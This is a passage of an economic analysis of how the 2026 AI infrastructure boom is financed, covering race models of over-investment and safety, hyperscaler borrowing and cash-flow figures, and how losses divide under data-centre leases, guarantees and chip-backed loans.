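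That comparison can't show how much harm debt does, because the bad outcome combines weaker AI with financial trouble. Isolating the effect of debt would require comparing the bad outcome with the same fall in productivity in an industry that had borrowed nothing.

The estimates of over-investment also depend heavily on how spending translates into market share. A race is less wasteful when a company can't buy a dominant position just by outspending its rivals. For example, if market shares depended on the square root of spending, two companies competing for a fixed prize of 100 would spend 12.5 each instead of 25.

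Some of the excess may be a transfer from buyers to chipmakers rather than waste. Chia Der Jiun, head of Singapore's monetary authority, said in a speech reported by TechNode Global that competition for scarce chips and energy had raised the unit cost of computing. If a chipmaker charges far more than a chip costs to make, the difference is profit for the chipmaker, so an estimate that counts the full price as a cost to society would overstate the waste.

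### Committing before demand is known

Companies often have to order chips and buildings before they know how many customers they will have. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the rush to invest early for a head start makes the industry more vulnerable and a bust more likely.

Suppose two companies compete for a market that will be worth either 200 or 40, with equal chance. If both wait to learn its size before spending, each spends 50 if the market is large or 10 if it is small, and makes a profit either way. If both commit now, they plan for the average market of 120 and spend 30 each. Each then earns 100 and keeps 70 if the market is large, but earns 20 and loses 10 if it is small.

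The average profit is 30 per company whether the companies wait or commit early, but committing early makes a loss possible. The example contains no debt, so the possible loss comes entirely from the timing of the commitment.

If waiting is safer and just as profitable on average, companies need some other reason to hurry. One is that early spending may win customers whom rivals would find hard to win back. Another is that companies that wait may find no chips or power left to buy. The BIS warns that shortages may worsen over-investment as companies try to lock in future capacity with long contracts. These contracts protect each buyer against shortages but leave all of them exposed to weak demand.

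### What debt adds

Suppose two companies racing for a fixed prize of 100 have only 15 each in cash. If they can't borrow, each spends 15 to win 50 on average, for a gain of 35. If they can borrow cheaply, each spends 25 and its average gain falls to 25. Each would choose to borrow if the other did, but the loans leave both worse off.

Chia similarly said that relatively easy financing and the hyperscalers' large cash flows were sustaining the AI race, and that it might slow if investors stopped believing in it and charged more. In the simple contest, though, charging more has a limited effect. If the companies had to pay 10% interest on everything they spent, each would spend 22.7 instead of 25. Lenders would slow the race much more by refusing to lend than by raising their rates.

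In the example of early commitment, each company loses 10 if the market is small. Borrowing can shift part of that loss to lenders, but the total grows only if a default forces the company to sell its chips for less than they could earn in use.

A fire sale is a forced sale at a price below what the asset is worth to its best user. Rungcharoenkitkul cites Shleifer and Vishny's 1992 work on this problem. The buyers who could make the best use of a specialised asset are usually in the seller's industry, and they are likely to be short of money at the same time. An outsider may have the cash but little use for the asset. AI chips are a good example, because the companies best able to use a large cluster of them are other AI and cloud companies.

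Suppose a cloud company owns 1,000 chips worth 10 each and owes 7,000. Its loan caps its debt at 80% of the chips' value. If demand weakens and the chips fall to 8, they are worth 8,000 and the company can owe only 6,400. It is 600 over the limit, but it must sell 375 chips to repay enough debt. Selling 75 would raise 600, but the limit would also fall because the company would own fewer chips.

If many companies do this at once, the price may fall further. At a price of 7, the company would have to sell about 360 more chips, leaving it with little more than a quarter of its original chips. If it had owed 4,000 at the start, the price could have halved before it had to sell any. More debt can therefore lead to larger losses in a bust, as it does in Rungcharoenkitkul's model, even if demand falls by the same amount.

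In a fire sale, part of the seller's loss is the buyer's gain. When the equipment is long-lived, a bust can leave newcomers with cheap capacity. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that AI chips, unlike the telecom equipment newcomers bought cheaply after the 2001 bust, wear out or go out of date too quickly for this to happen. If so, less of what owners and lenders lose will become a gain for others.

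Suppose a chipmaker buys a stake in an AI developer. The developer rents computing from a cloud company, which buys its chips from the chipmaker. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses a customer and may cancel its chip orders. The chipmaker would then lose sales as well as its stake. In a network analysis, Rungcharoenkitkul finds that one company's failure can spread through such connections, especially when they are more concentrated in a few companies.

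Companies can also compete less intensely when one owns a stake in another. If one of two companies competing for a fixed prize of 100 owned a fifth of the other, it would spend about 20 instead of 25, because it would bear part of the losses it caused the other. But a stake that brings new money to a developer also helps it commit to more computing. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that early commitment through circular financing or debt makes a bust more likely.

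Competition and early commitment would therefore cause over-investment and some losses even if companies paid for everything themselves. The case for worrying about debt is that it lets companies spend beyond their cash and turns disappointing revenue into defaults and forced sales. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* similarly argues that innovation-driven bubbles can bring real benefits when funded with equity, and that policymakers have little reason for concern unless the bubble encourages risk-taking elsewhere and AI investment relies on bank credit.

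### Would a very large payoff justify the spending?

If AI turns out to be worth far more than expected, spending that looks excessive today could prove efficient. In the earlier example, two companies spend a total of 225 when they expect revenue of 20√X. If revenue turns out to be 50% higher, at 30√X, the efficient level of spending is also 225.

This result depends on the companies being surprised. If they had expected 30√X from the beginning, they would have spent about 506, again 2.25 times the efficient level. A larger prize doesn't by itself remove the waste from a race, because it also gives companies more to compete for. It can remove the waste if shortages of chips and power stop them from spending as much as they would like.

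The efficient level of investment also depends on benefits to customers. If AI companies earn 20√X but customers get another 10√X of value that they don't pay for, the efficient level is again 225. The race would then correct companies' tendency to invest too little when they can't charge for all the value they create. Harm to outsiders lowers the efficient level. These spillovers are hard to measure, and plausible estimates could change the conclusion in either direction.

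Some economists try to estimate the payoff from AI by looking at how much companies invest. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology companies spent on capex in 2025, and from forecasts that this would roughly double in 2026. They argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match the spending, and they choose the size of a future productivity boom that would explain the investment.

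According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, if AI firms' investment is rational, it implies a productivity boom of about 170% in the AI sector. In a standard investment model, this raises GDP by 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030. Windfall Trust considers the 5-point figure the most useful for decisions because the higher ones depend on further, speculative booms. Even the 5-point figure requires strong assumptions, including about market power.

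A contest makes it harder to infer the expected payoff from spending. An observer who saw two companies spend 225 and assumed this was efficient would conclude that they expected revenue of 30√X, which is 50% more than they actually expected. Companies can each act rationally and still together spend more than the market will repay. High investment is therefore some evidence that companies expect a boom, but weaker evidence that the boom will be large enough to cover everyone's costs.

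Caballero (2026) suggests another way excessive optimism could turn out well. High valuations encourage investment in AI, which shifts income towards owners of capital, who save more of it. Their savings eventually lower interest rates and can support a permanently larger stock of capital, even after the valuations fall. The economy gains from investors' temporary optimism, though the investors may not. But Caballero expects interest rates to rise during the transition, so an indebted company that had to refinance then could fail before the benefits arrived.

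More capable AI might also fail to bring in enough revenue. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation could shrink the consumer market that makes further innovation profitable. The BIS describes a scenario in which growth rises and then falls below its historical trend, because displaced workers have less to spend and companies see too little demand to justify automating the next task. In another scenario, AI increasingly improves itself and growth accelerates without this limit. The technology works in both scenarios, so AI's capability alone doesn't determine whether investment in it will pay off.

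### A race that also affects safety

So far we have considered only the financial risk of more spending. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at many different kinds of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed makes a company more likely to get there first but leaves less for safety, which raises the chance of catastrophe.

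If more companies share the same total resources, they devote a larger fraction to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of companies, a company's expected payoff from reaching AGI turns negative after allowing for the danger, but companies race anyway.

A numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 to a company if nothing goes wrong, and that a catastrophe would cost every company 300, whoever caused it. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the expected payoff from reaching AGI first is:

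(1 − p) × 100 − p × 300 = 100 − 400p

The payoff is zero when p is 25%. If p is 20% with three companies and 30% with five, the winner's expected payoff is 20 with three and −20 with five. With five companies, the winner would therefore be better off if nobody built AGI.

But one company can't choose that. If it drops out and a rival wins, it still faces a 30% chance of losing 300, for an expected payoff of −90. Winning has an expected payoff of −20, so it would rather win. The possible loss of 300 doesn't affect this comparison, because the company faces it either way. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), companies affected by a catastrophe whether or not they compete "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." A company that thinks its rivals are less careful has an even stronger reason to stay in the race.

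This could explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while investing heavily in AI, and why companies might sincerely want regulation that would slow them all down. It doesn't show that this is their reason, since a company could also support regulation because it expects the rules to burden its competitors more.

### What more money does on each side of the cutoff

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of companies is below the cutoff, more resources can also lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives, because companies can invest in safety as well as speed. Above the cutoff, more resources raise that chance.

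This is probably because the value of extra speed changes. If a company expects to gain from AGI and is already moving fast, more speed improves its chances of winning only a little, so it has reason to spend new money on safety to protect that gain. A company that expects AGI to be harmful on balance would prefer it to come later, which gives it some reason to hold back. But if all its rivals have more money, AGI will come soon anyway, so holding back delays it less and the company has less reason to do it.

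Even below the cutoff, extra money may not make the next decade safer. Suppose it raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 40% to 60%, but lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe from 20% to 15%. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years then rises from 8% to 9%, because the higher chance of AGI outweighs the improvement in its safety.

Easier outside funding can also increase the number of companies. If frontier AI were funded only from the profits of a few hyperscalers, few independent developers could compete with them. Loans to data-centre companies that serve independent developers allow more of these developers to compete. Each company might then have enough money for good safety work, but the number of companies could still push the industry past the cutoff. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then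 support those that remain.

A bust could have mixed effects on safety for the same reason. If it drove out the weaker developers, fewer companies would be racing. But the survivors might have less money, which would make AGI more dangerous if the industry is below the cutoff. Nobody knows whether it is, because that depends on how much companies expect to gain from AGI, how much they would lose in a catastrophe, and how well safety spending works, and estimates of all three vary enormously.

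### Where the safety result could fail

The model assumes that speed and safety compete for the same resources. That seems reasonable for skilled researchers' time and scarce chips, but some safety work also makes an AI system more reliable and easier to sell. The more safety work has these benefits, the less pressure developers face to sacrifice safety.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing companies may release AI too early when being first brings an advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. They may also enter the market too late, because they prefer to learn from their rivals' experiments. A company with large debts has less time to wait for those lessons.

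According to UChicago Harris, if one company could convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should respond by slowing down too. Debt and long computing contracts mostly commit a company to the opposite, since it has to earn enough to pay for the capacity it has promised to use. The company could still commit separately to safety, but rivals might doubt that it would keep that promise if its payments came due during a delay.

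*Racing to Ruin* models two companies whose development work creates a risk of disaster. A company that stops can't restart, because it would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. It can keep earning from the technology it has already built, but its rival may reduce those earnings by continuing. Large debt payments would make it harder for the company to cover its costs from this lower income, and so harder to stop.

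The main gap between the models concerns the terms of companies' financing. Rungcharoenkitkul studies what happens when companies can't repay, but measures the damage in investment and financial losses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study safety, but take a company's resources as given, with no lender to repay. A loan and a sale of new shares could give a company the same amount to spend on safety. But the loan would make a slow year more dangerous, so the company might put more of the borrowed money into speed. New shares wouldn't create that pressure, so they better fit the case in which extra money improves safety.

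## How far the shift to borrowing has gone

Until 2026, the largest technology companies could pay for most of their AI investment with cash from their own operations. By October of that year, Amazon and Alphabet were spending more on capital expenditure than their operating cash flow, and companies across the industry had sold hundreds of billions of dollars of new debt. Operating cash flow still covers about four-fifths of Amazon and Alphabet's capital expenditure.

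### Little debt at the start

The companies leading the boom began it with unusually little debt. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had historically owed substantially less relative to their assets than other American companies outside finance.

Capex was already using up their spare cash, though. Aldasoro and colleagues noted that free cash flow at the five had fallen below capex. That alone doesn't mean a company has to borrow, because free cash flow is what remains after capex. If a company's operations bring in 100 and it spends 60 on capex, its free cash flow is 40, which is less than its capex but still money to spare. If capex then rises to 110 while operations still bring in 100, the company has to find 10 somewhere else.

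Aldasoro and colleagues found that private-credit funds' loans to AI-related companies had also grown, from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and from less than 1% of all outstanding private credit to almost 8%. Funds made over $40 billion of new loans to such companies in 2025, compared with about $3 billion in 2010. If lending keeps pace with forecasts of AI investment, outstanding loans could reach $300–600 billion by 2030.

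The BIS total of $200 billion is a rough guide to how much data-centre builders owe. It covers every company that the data provider PitchBook files under AI, big data or cloud technology, including software companies that may never build a data centre. The average loan was $169 million, nearly twice the average in other sectors, but lenders have committed $34.5 billion to the SPV buying chips for Anthropic. That is about a sixth of the BIS total, so a few deals of this size could soon make the total out of date.

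Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate, based on data from before the borrowing of 2026.

### The surge of 2026

In November 2026, the US Federal Reserve published its first detailed look at how companies are financing data centres. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. The Fed also estimated that companies had more than $1.1 trillion of public debt outstanding for advanced computing. If the two figures cover the same kinds of debt, companies took on roughly three-fifths of the outstanding amount in 2026.

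Investment-grade technology companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, issued most of the debt for advanced computing, according to the Chinese-language *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026). Advanced computing's share of the investment-grade debt issued by non-financial companies rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026.

The Fed attributes the timing to strong cash flows, which had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow until this year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). FactSet found that borrowing has risen sharply as a share of capex since 2024, which fits this explanation.

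Fan reports that companies used to rely on ordinary corporate bonds but now also use private loans, project finance and structured credit (securities that pay investors out of a pool of loans or leases). A total that covers only corporate bonds therefore misses more of the borrowing than it would have a few years ago.

### What the companies' accounts show

Amazon's operating cash flow has grown, but its capex has grown faster. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) gives operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, up 29% from $130.7 billion a year earlier. Over the same period, capex rose by $94.8 billion, to about $210.7 billion. The extra operating cash paid for only about 40% of the extra capex, and free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

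Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capex in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). It spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter and expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026 (Bao, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Another year of 29% growth would lift operating cash flow to about $217 billion, which would almost cover the 2026 capex but not a much larger budget in 2027.

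Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter, 121% of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its operating cash flow apparently didn't cover capex in the second quarter either, since *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company burned $5.9 billion in the previous quarter.

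Alphabet raised much more than it needed to cover its third-quarter shortfall. According to Rijo, it sold $28.7 billion of notes (a kind of bond) and $12.4 billion of stock, a total of $41.1 billion, when its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. That left about $32 billion before any dividends, share buybacks or repayments of old debt. The company may have been preparing for the fourth quarter, when it has to spend another $63–73 billion to meet its plan for 2026. If its operations bring in about $42 billion again, the fourth-quarter gap will be $21–31 billion, which the extra money would cover.

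Companies often borrow early if they think money may become harder to raise later, so the amount a company borrows in a quarter may not match its cash shortfall.

Alphabet also started with very little debt, which makes the percentage increase look dramatic. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that Alphabet's long-term debt rose by about 479% in a year, to nearly six times its earlier level.

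Oracle's position is weaker, since Eufinger and Sakasai expect its operations to cover only about half of its 2026 capex. The building boom has made Meta's free cash flow negative, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Fortune reported the same month that Meta planned up to $145 billion of capex for 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion.

### Why published totals differ

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 range from less than $230 billion to more than $680 billion, mostly because they include different things. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) collects several of them, and the table adds the main figures for debt outstanding.

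| What the figure covers | Amount | New or outstanding | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds sold by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | $228–296 billion | New in 2026 | EconoTimes |
| All investment-grade AI bonds | About $368 billion | New in 2026 | EconoTimes |
| One market estimate of all AI-related debt | $599 billion | New in 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Broader measures that include high-yield debt | $570–680 billion | New in 2026 | EconoTimes |
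| The Fed's measure for advanced computing | Over $680 billion | New, by October 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Public debt for advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion | Outstanding, October 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Private-credit loans to AI-related companies | Over $200 billion | Outstanding, as of the January 2026 bulletin | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| All recorded debt of seven large technology companies | About $800 billion | Outstanding, 2026 | Lichtenberg |

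The narrowest estimate covers only bonds that the five hyperscalers sold in their own names. Counting every investment-grade borrower adds roughly $70–140 billion. The broader measures add another $200–310 billion, partly from high-yield debt, which companies with weaker credit ratings sell at higher interest rates. These differences are approximate, because the estimates may come from analysts who define AI debt differently. Still, $368 billion is a little over half of $680 billion, which fits the finding that investment-grade companies issued most of the debt.

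Private deals are harder to count. A company normally has to register bonds with the securities regulator before selling them to the American public. An exemption called Rule 144A lets large institutions buy unregistered bonds and trade them among themselves. Another, Section 4(a)(2), lets a company place debt directly with a limited group of investors. According to EconoTimes, the Fed counts Rule 144A deals but not Section 4(a)(2) placements. The Fed's total is larger than the $599 billion estimate, but each may include deals that the other omits.

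New debt is also different from outstanding debt. If a company sells $10 billion of bonds to repay $10 billion of old ones, it has issued $10 billion but owes no more than before. New issuance measures how much companies borrow from lenders in a given year, while outstanding debt measures how much they will eventually have to repay or refinance. Adding up the table's rows would count many bonds several times.

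The $800 billion figure covers all the debt of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, whatever they borrowed it for. It leaves out the debt of the developers, neoclouds and SPVs that borrow to build data centres for them. The Fed's estimate of debt for advanced computing can therefore be larger than the total debt of seven of the biggest companies involved.

Accounts of the Fed's work differ on when the seven companies' debt passed $800 billion. In a speech on 16 November, the Fed governor Michael Barr said their recorded debt "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end", as Lichtenberg quotes him, which implies that it had not yet done so. But EconoTimes says that the Fed's data put it above $800 billion by the end of June. Barr's own words are probably better evidence than a news summary, but he may have been using a slightly different definition of debt,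 so the date remains unsettled. Both accounts put the debt close to $800 billion in the second half of 2026, so the disagreement makes little difference to how indebted the companies are.

### The case that the shift is modest

The seven companies' $800 billion debt is less alarming given how much they earn. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash in a year, and Alphabet's brought in cash at a rate of about $169 billion a year in the third quarter. If these two companies stopped investing, they could repay the debt of all seven in less than two and a half years. They won't stop, but the comparison shows that they are far from being unable to pay.

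Their earnings are also growing. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rose 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years. Newsroom America reports that AWS's operating income rose 56%, from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026). Bao reports that AWS has an order backlog of $578 billion, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the company could afford its plans. Borrowing to build capacity is an ordinary way to grow if the capacity earns money soon after it opens.

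AI borrowing has not made American business as a whole more indebted relative to the economy. The Federal Reserve's *Borrowing by Businesses and Households* shows that the total debt of businesses and households grew more slowly than GDP, and Fan reports that business debt was still falling relative to GDP in November. But that ratio remained in the top quarter of its historical range, and it can fall nationally even while one industry borrows heavily.

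Some of the outside money is equity, which companies never have to repay. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 was worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, and Alphabet had priced its $84.75 billion share sale in June. The two sales total about $166 billion, equal to roughly a quarter of the new debt in the Fed's total.

These share sales show that AI companies need more money than their operations provide, and that not all of it comes from debt. It is more accurate to say that the companies have shifted from internal cash to outside funding, most of it debt, than to say that they have replaced profits with debt.

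The case for calm describes the large companies' current position better than it predicts their future, because their spending plans are growing so quickly. Ifeng reports that Alphabet expects capex of more than $300 billion in 2027. To pay for that from its operations, Alphabet would need to raise its operating cash flow by at least 77% from its third-quarter rate. If operating cash flow grew by 30%, Alphabet would have to find about $80 billion elsewhere. It could probably borrow that much without difficulty, but after several years of doing so it would no longer be lightly indebted.

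The large companies could still change course by cutting capex, which is the main reason a hyperscaler with negative free cash flow is safer than a business that loses money on its ordinary operations. But it is easy to overestimate how much they can cut, because they have already promised to pay for some of the capacity they will use in later years.

### Who depends most on outside money

One way to compare the companies is by how much of their capex their operating cash flow could not cover. They had to fund that part from savings, new shares or borrowing.

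| Company | Period | Share of capex beyond operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2026, projected | About 50% |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | About 20% |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | About 18% |

Oracle clearly depends most on outside money. It also has less room for error, because its credit rating is only one notch above speculative grade.

Amazon and Alphabet are too close to rank with confidence. Amazon's figure covers a full year, including the holiday season, while Alphabet's covers a single quarter, which an unusually large bill or tax payment could distort. If Alphabet meets its spending plan and its operations bring in as much as before, its share for the fourth quarter will be between 33% and 42%.

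Meta also has negative free cash flow, so it probably belongs near Amazon and Alphabet. Its recorded debt may understate its reliance on lenders, because a separate venture raised the $27 billion for Hyperion. Microsoft is harder to place, because it will need outside money only if its operations bring in less than its $170 billion of capex, and the budget alone doesn't show whether they will.

Most neoclouds would probably rank above Oracle, because they borrow heavily to buy chips and have no large, older business to support them. A sudden loss of funding would also be most likely to stop construction at these companies.

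The measure works poorly for independent developers. Because Anthropic rents most of its computing, cash from its operations easily covered its capital spending in the first half of 2026, so by this measure it needed no outside money. But it sold shares a few months later, and other companies had borrowed billions to provide the computing it rents.

### What the accounts leave out

Recorded debt leaves out many payments that companies have promised to make. Lichtenberg reports that the seven companies in the Fed's data have more than $3 trillion of guarantees, purchase contracts and leases that haven't started. Barr said these commitments had grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that Alphabet alone lists $1.08 trillion of commitments. Some of this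 money will pay for ordinary purchases over many years, so it shouldn't be added to the debt, but a company with little recorded debt may still have many fixed payments ahead.

The accounts don't show how much of the spending is for AI, either. D'Innocenzio notes that Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites. It is just as hard to tell which debt pays for AI. Suppose a company has 100 in cash and needs 100 for data centres and 50 for warehouses. It could spend its cash on the data centres and borrow for the warehouses, or pay for the warehouses in cash and borrow half the cost of the data centres. It would borrow 50 either way, but an analyst might count none of it as AI debt in the first case and all of it in the second.

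Operating cash flow is a better guide than profit to what a company can afford. Gains on shares it holds can raise its reported profit, but they provide no cash for data centres unless it sells the shares. Newsroom America reports that Amazon's net income fell in the third quarter, from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion, mainly because the year-earlier figure included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its investments in Anthropic.

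But even operating cash flow may begin as outside money. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI developer, which spends it on computing from a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler records the $10 billion as revenue and, setting aside its costs, as operating cash flow. If it then spends the money on chips, its accounts show capex funded from its own operations, although the money came from the developer's investors. If the investors stop investing, the hyperscaler loses that income and may need to borrow to continue building.

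The problem is greater when the hyperscaler is one of those investors, because some of the money it invests returns to it as revenue. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes it hard to judge how much real demand there is for AI. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing, so part of AWS's growth may depend on Anthropic's ability to keep raising money. To measure that part, an analyst would need to know how much each developer pays each cloud company and how much of that the developer could pay from its own sales.

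## Who takes the loss under the contracts

The only way to find out who would lose money if a company's data centres earned less than expected is to trace the payments through the contracts, because the company's debt total doesn't show it. A hyperscaler may have promised to cover most of a project's losses even if the project's debt isn't in its accounts. If a fund holds a loan secured on a data centre, its repayment may in practice depend on whether one AI developer pays its bills.

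### A bond in the hyperscaler's own name

When Meta sells an ordinary bond, it owes the money whatever happens to the data centre it builds. Meta (2026) reports $58.75 billion of senior unsecured notes at the end of March 2026. "Unsecured" means the holders have no claim on a particular building or chip, and "senior" means they are repaid before lower-ranking lenders.

Suppose Meta borrows 10 in this way for a data centre that turns out to be worth 4. Meta still owes 10, so its shareholders lose 6. The bondholders lose nothing unless Meta as a whole can't pay, which isn't likely soon. Meta held $57.8 billion of marketable securities at the end of March, almost enough to repay the notes without using its earnings.

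Bondholders can still lose money if they sell before maturity, though they should be repaid in full if they wait. Meta's notes, for example, had a market value of $55.9 billion, about 5% less than the company owed on them. Such a fall in price needn't reflect doubts about AI, because existing bonds also lose value when interest rates rise.

### Hyperion, a campus that Meta will rent

Meta put a separate company between itself and the lenders for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80% of a joint venture and Meta the other 20%. The owners committed to fund about $27 billion of development costs in those proportions. That money pays for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not for the AI chips, which go out of date much sooner.

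The $27 billion is the project's cost, but the debt is about as large. According to a Bloomberg report reproduced by invest24, the project raised more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, so lenders provided over 90% of the money. PIMCO, a large manager of bond funds, bought some of the debt.

| Term | What Meta agreed |
|---|---|
| Start of the leases | 2029 |
| Length | Four years at first, renewable up to 20 years in total |
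| Rent for the initial terms | About $12.31 billion |
| Right to leave | Meta can decline to renew |
| Guarantee | Covers any shortfall below a threshold of about $28 billion, which falls over time |
| Length of the guarantee | The first 16 years of operations |
| Meta's maximum exposure to loss | $45.99 billion |

The rent that Meta has firmly promised, about $3.1 billion a year, wouldn't be enough to repay the lenders. If the venture owed $27 billion at 6% interest when the leases began, more than half of the first year's rent would go to interest. Even if the venture put all the rest toward the loan, it would still owe about $21 billion when Meta could first leave. The lenders therefore need Meta either to stay or to compensate them for leaving.

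Under a residual value guarantee, Meta promises to make up the shortfall if the property is worth less than an agreed sum. The guarantee applies if Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met. If by 2033 the agreed sum had fallen to $25 billion and the campus were worth only $10 billion, Meta would pay $15 billion, on top of the $12.3 billion it had already paid in rent. It would then have spent $27.3 billion, about what the campus cost to build, for four years' use.

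The lenders could recover everything. They would be owed $21 billion by a venture with a $10 billion campus and $15 billion in cash, which would leave $4 billion for the owners. In this example, Meta would bear nearly all of the loss under the contract.

Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) also credits the guarantee with fuelling "a heated bidding war" among lenders to finance the project. Lenders still carry some risk, because the threshold falls over time and Meta pays only under the agreed conditions. According to invest24, the debt is rated A+, one step below Meta's AA-.

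Meta leaves the venture's debt off its balance sheet because it judges that it doesn't control the venture. Under the accounting rules, control depends on who directs the activities that most affect the venture's economic results. Meta concluded that those activities are finding future tenants and selling the buildings, and that it doesn't have the power to direct them, even though it manages the construction and the property. gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, listed this treatment as a "key audit matter". Auditors use that label for difficult judgements, so it doesn't mean EY found an error.

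Meta also records no liability for the guarantee, because it considers a payment "not probable". If there were a 10% chance that it would have to pay $15 billion, the expected cost would be $1.5 billion, but the accounts would show nothing. If AI demand weakened and the payment became probable, a large liability would appear at once, with little warning for anyone watching only Meta's recorded debt.

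Meta does disclose the rent, the threshold and the maximum exposure in its quarterly report. The maximum is much more than the cost of the campus because it adds together the rent, the full guarantee, Meta's existing stake and the money Meta still has to put in. Meta would lose that much only if it paid all the rent and the campus then proved worthless while the threshold was still at its highest.

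### How a shortfall divides

A guarantee with a lower cap leaves more of the loss with lenders. Suppose an SPV builds a campus for 27, using 24 of debt and 3 from its owners, and a hyperscaler guarantees up to 6 of any shortfall on the debt. The project fails, and the campus sells for 15, which leaves the debt 9 short. The owners lose their 3, the hyperscaler pays 6, and the lenders lose the remaining 3. If the guarantee were capped at 4, the lenders would lose 5.

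The lenders receive the 15, which leaves 9 unpaid. The hyperscaler pays 6 of that, and the lenders lose the other 3. The owners lose the 3 they put in. The three losses add up to 12, the difference between what the campus cost and what it sold for.

lenders' loss = debt − sale price − guarantee cap, or zero if that is negative

| Sale price | Owners lose | Guarantor loses | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
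| 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

If the campus sells for 20, the lenders lose nothing, and the only change for them is that a payment comes from a different company. Below 18, the guarantee has run out and the lenders bear the full amount of any further fall in price. A loan like this can look very safe through a moderate fall in price and then lose a lot in a severe one.

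If the hyperscaler also owned a fifth of the SPV, it would lose another 0.6 at a sale price of 15. It would then lose 6.6 in total, more than half of the overall loss of 12, even though it had never recorded the project's debt as its own. If the guarantee were like the one for Hyperion and covered any shortfall below a set value, here 24, instead of capping the payment at 6, the hyperscaler would pay 9 under it and the lenders would lose nothing.

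Lenders to the same campus can also agree that some will be repaid before others. Suppose senior lenders provided 18 of the 24 and collect first, while junior lenders provided the other 6 in return for higher interest. At a sale price of 21, the junior lenders lose half their money and the senior lenders lose none. At 14, the junior lenders lose everything and the senior lenders lose 4.

All of this assumes that the guarantor can pay. If it paid only 3 of the 6 it had promised, the lenders' loss at a sale price of 15 would double to 6. Meta is unlikely to fall short, but the risk is greater when the guarantor's own business depends on the same demand for AI as the project.

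### CoreWeave and loans against chips

A neocloud has no older business to borrow against, so it offers lenders its chips and its contracts with the customers who will use them as collateral. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has borrowed this way through subsidiaries. In July 2025, for example, it announced a $2.6 billion loan to pay for equipment for its contract with OpenAI.

The subsidiary owns the chips and collects the customer's payments, so the lenders can be repaid before the rest of the company gets anything. Customers often sign take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it.

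Suppose a neocloud's subsidiary buys chips for 10, borrowing 8 and using 2 of the neocloud's own money. Two years later it still owes 5, but the chips would sell for only 3. If the customer keeps paying, the lenders get all their money back even though the chips are worth less than the loan. If the customer ordered too much capacity, it bears the loss by paying for idle chips.

If the customer goes bankrupt, the lenders can take the chips and sell them for 3. The lenders then lose 2, unless the parent company has guaranteed the loan or another customer rents the chips at a good price. The neocloud's owners lose what remained of their stake.

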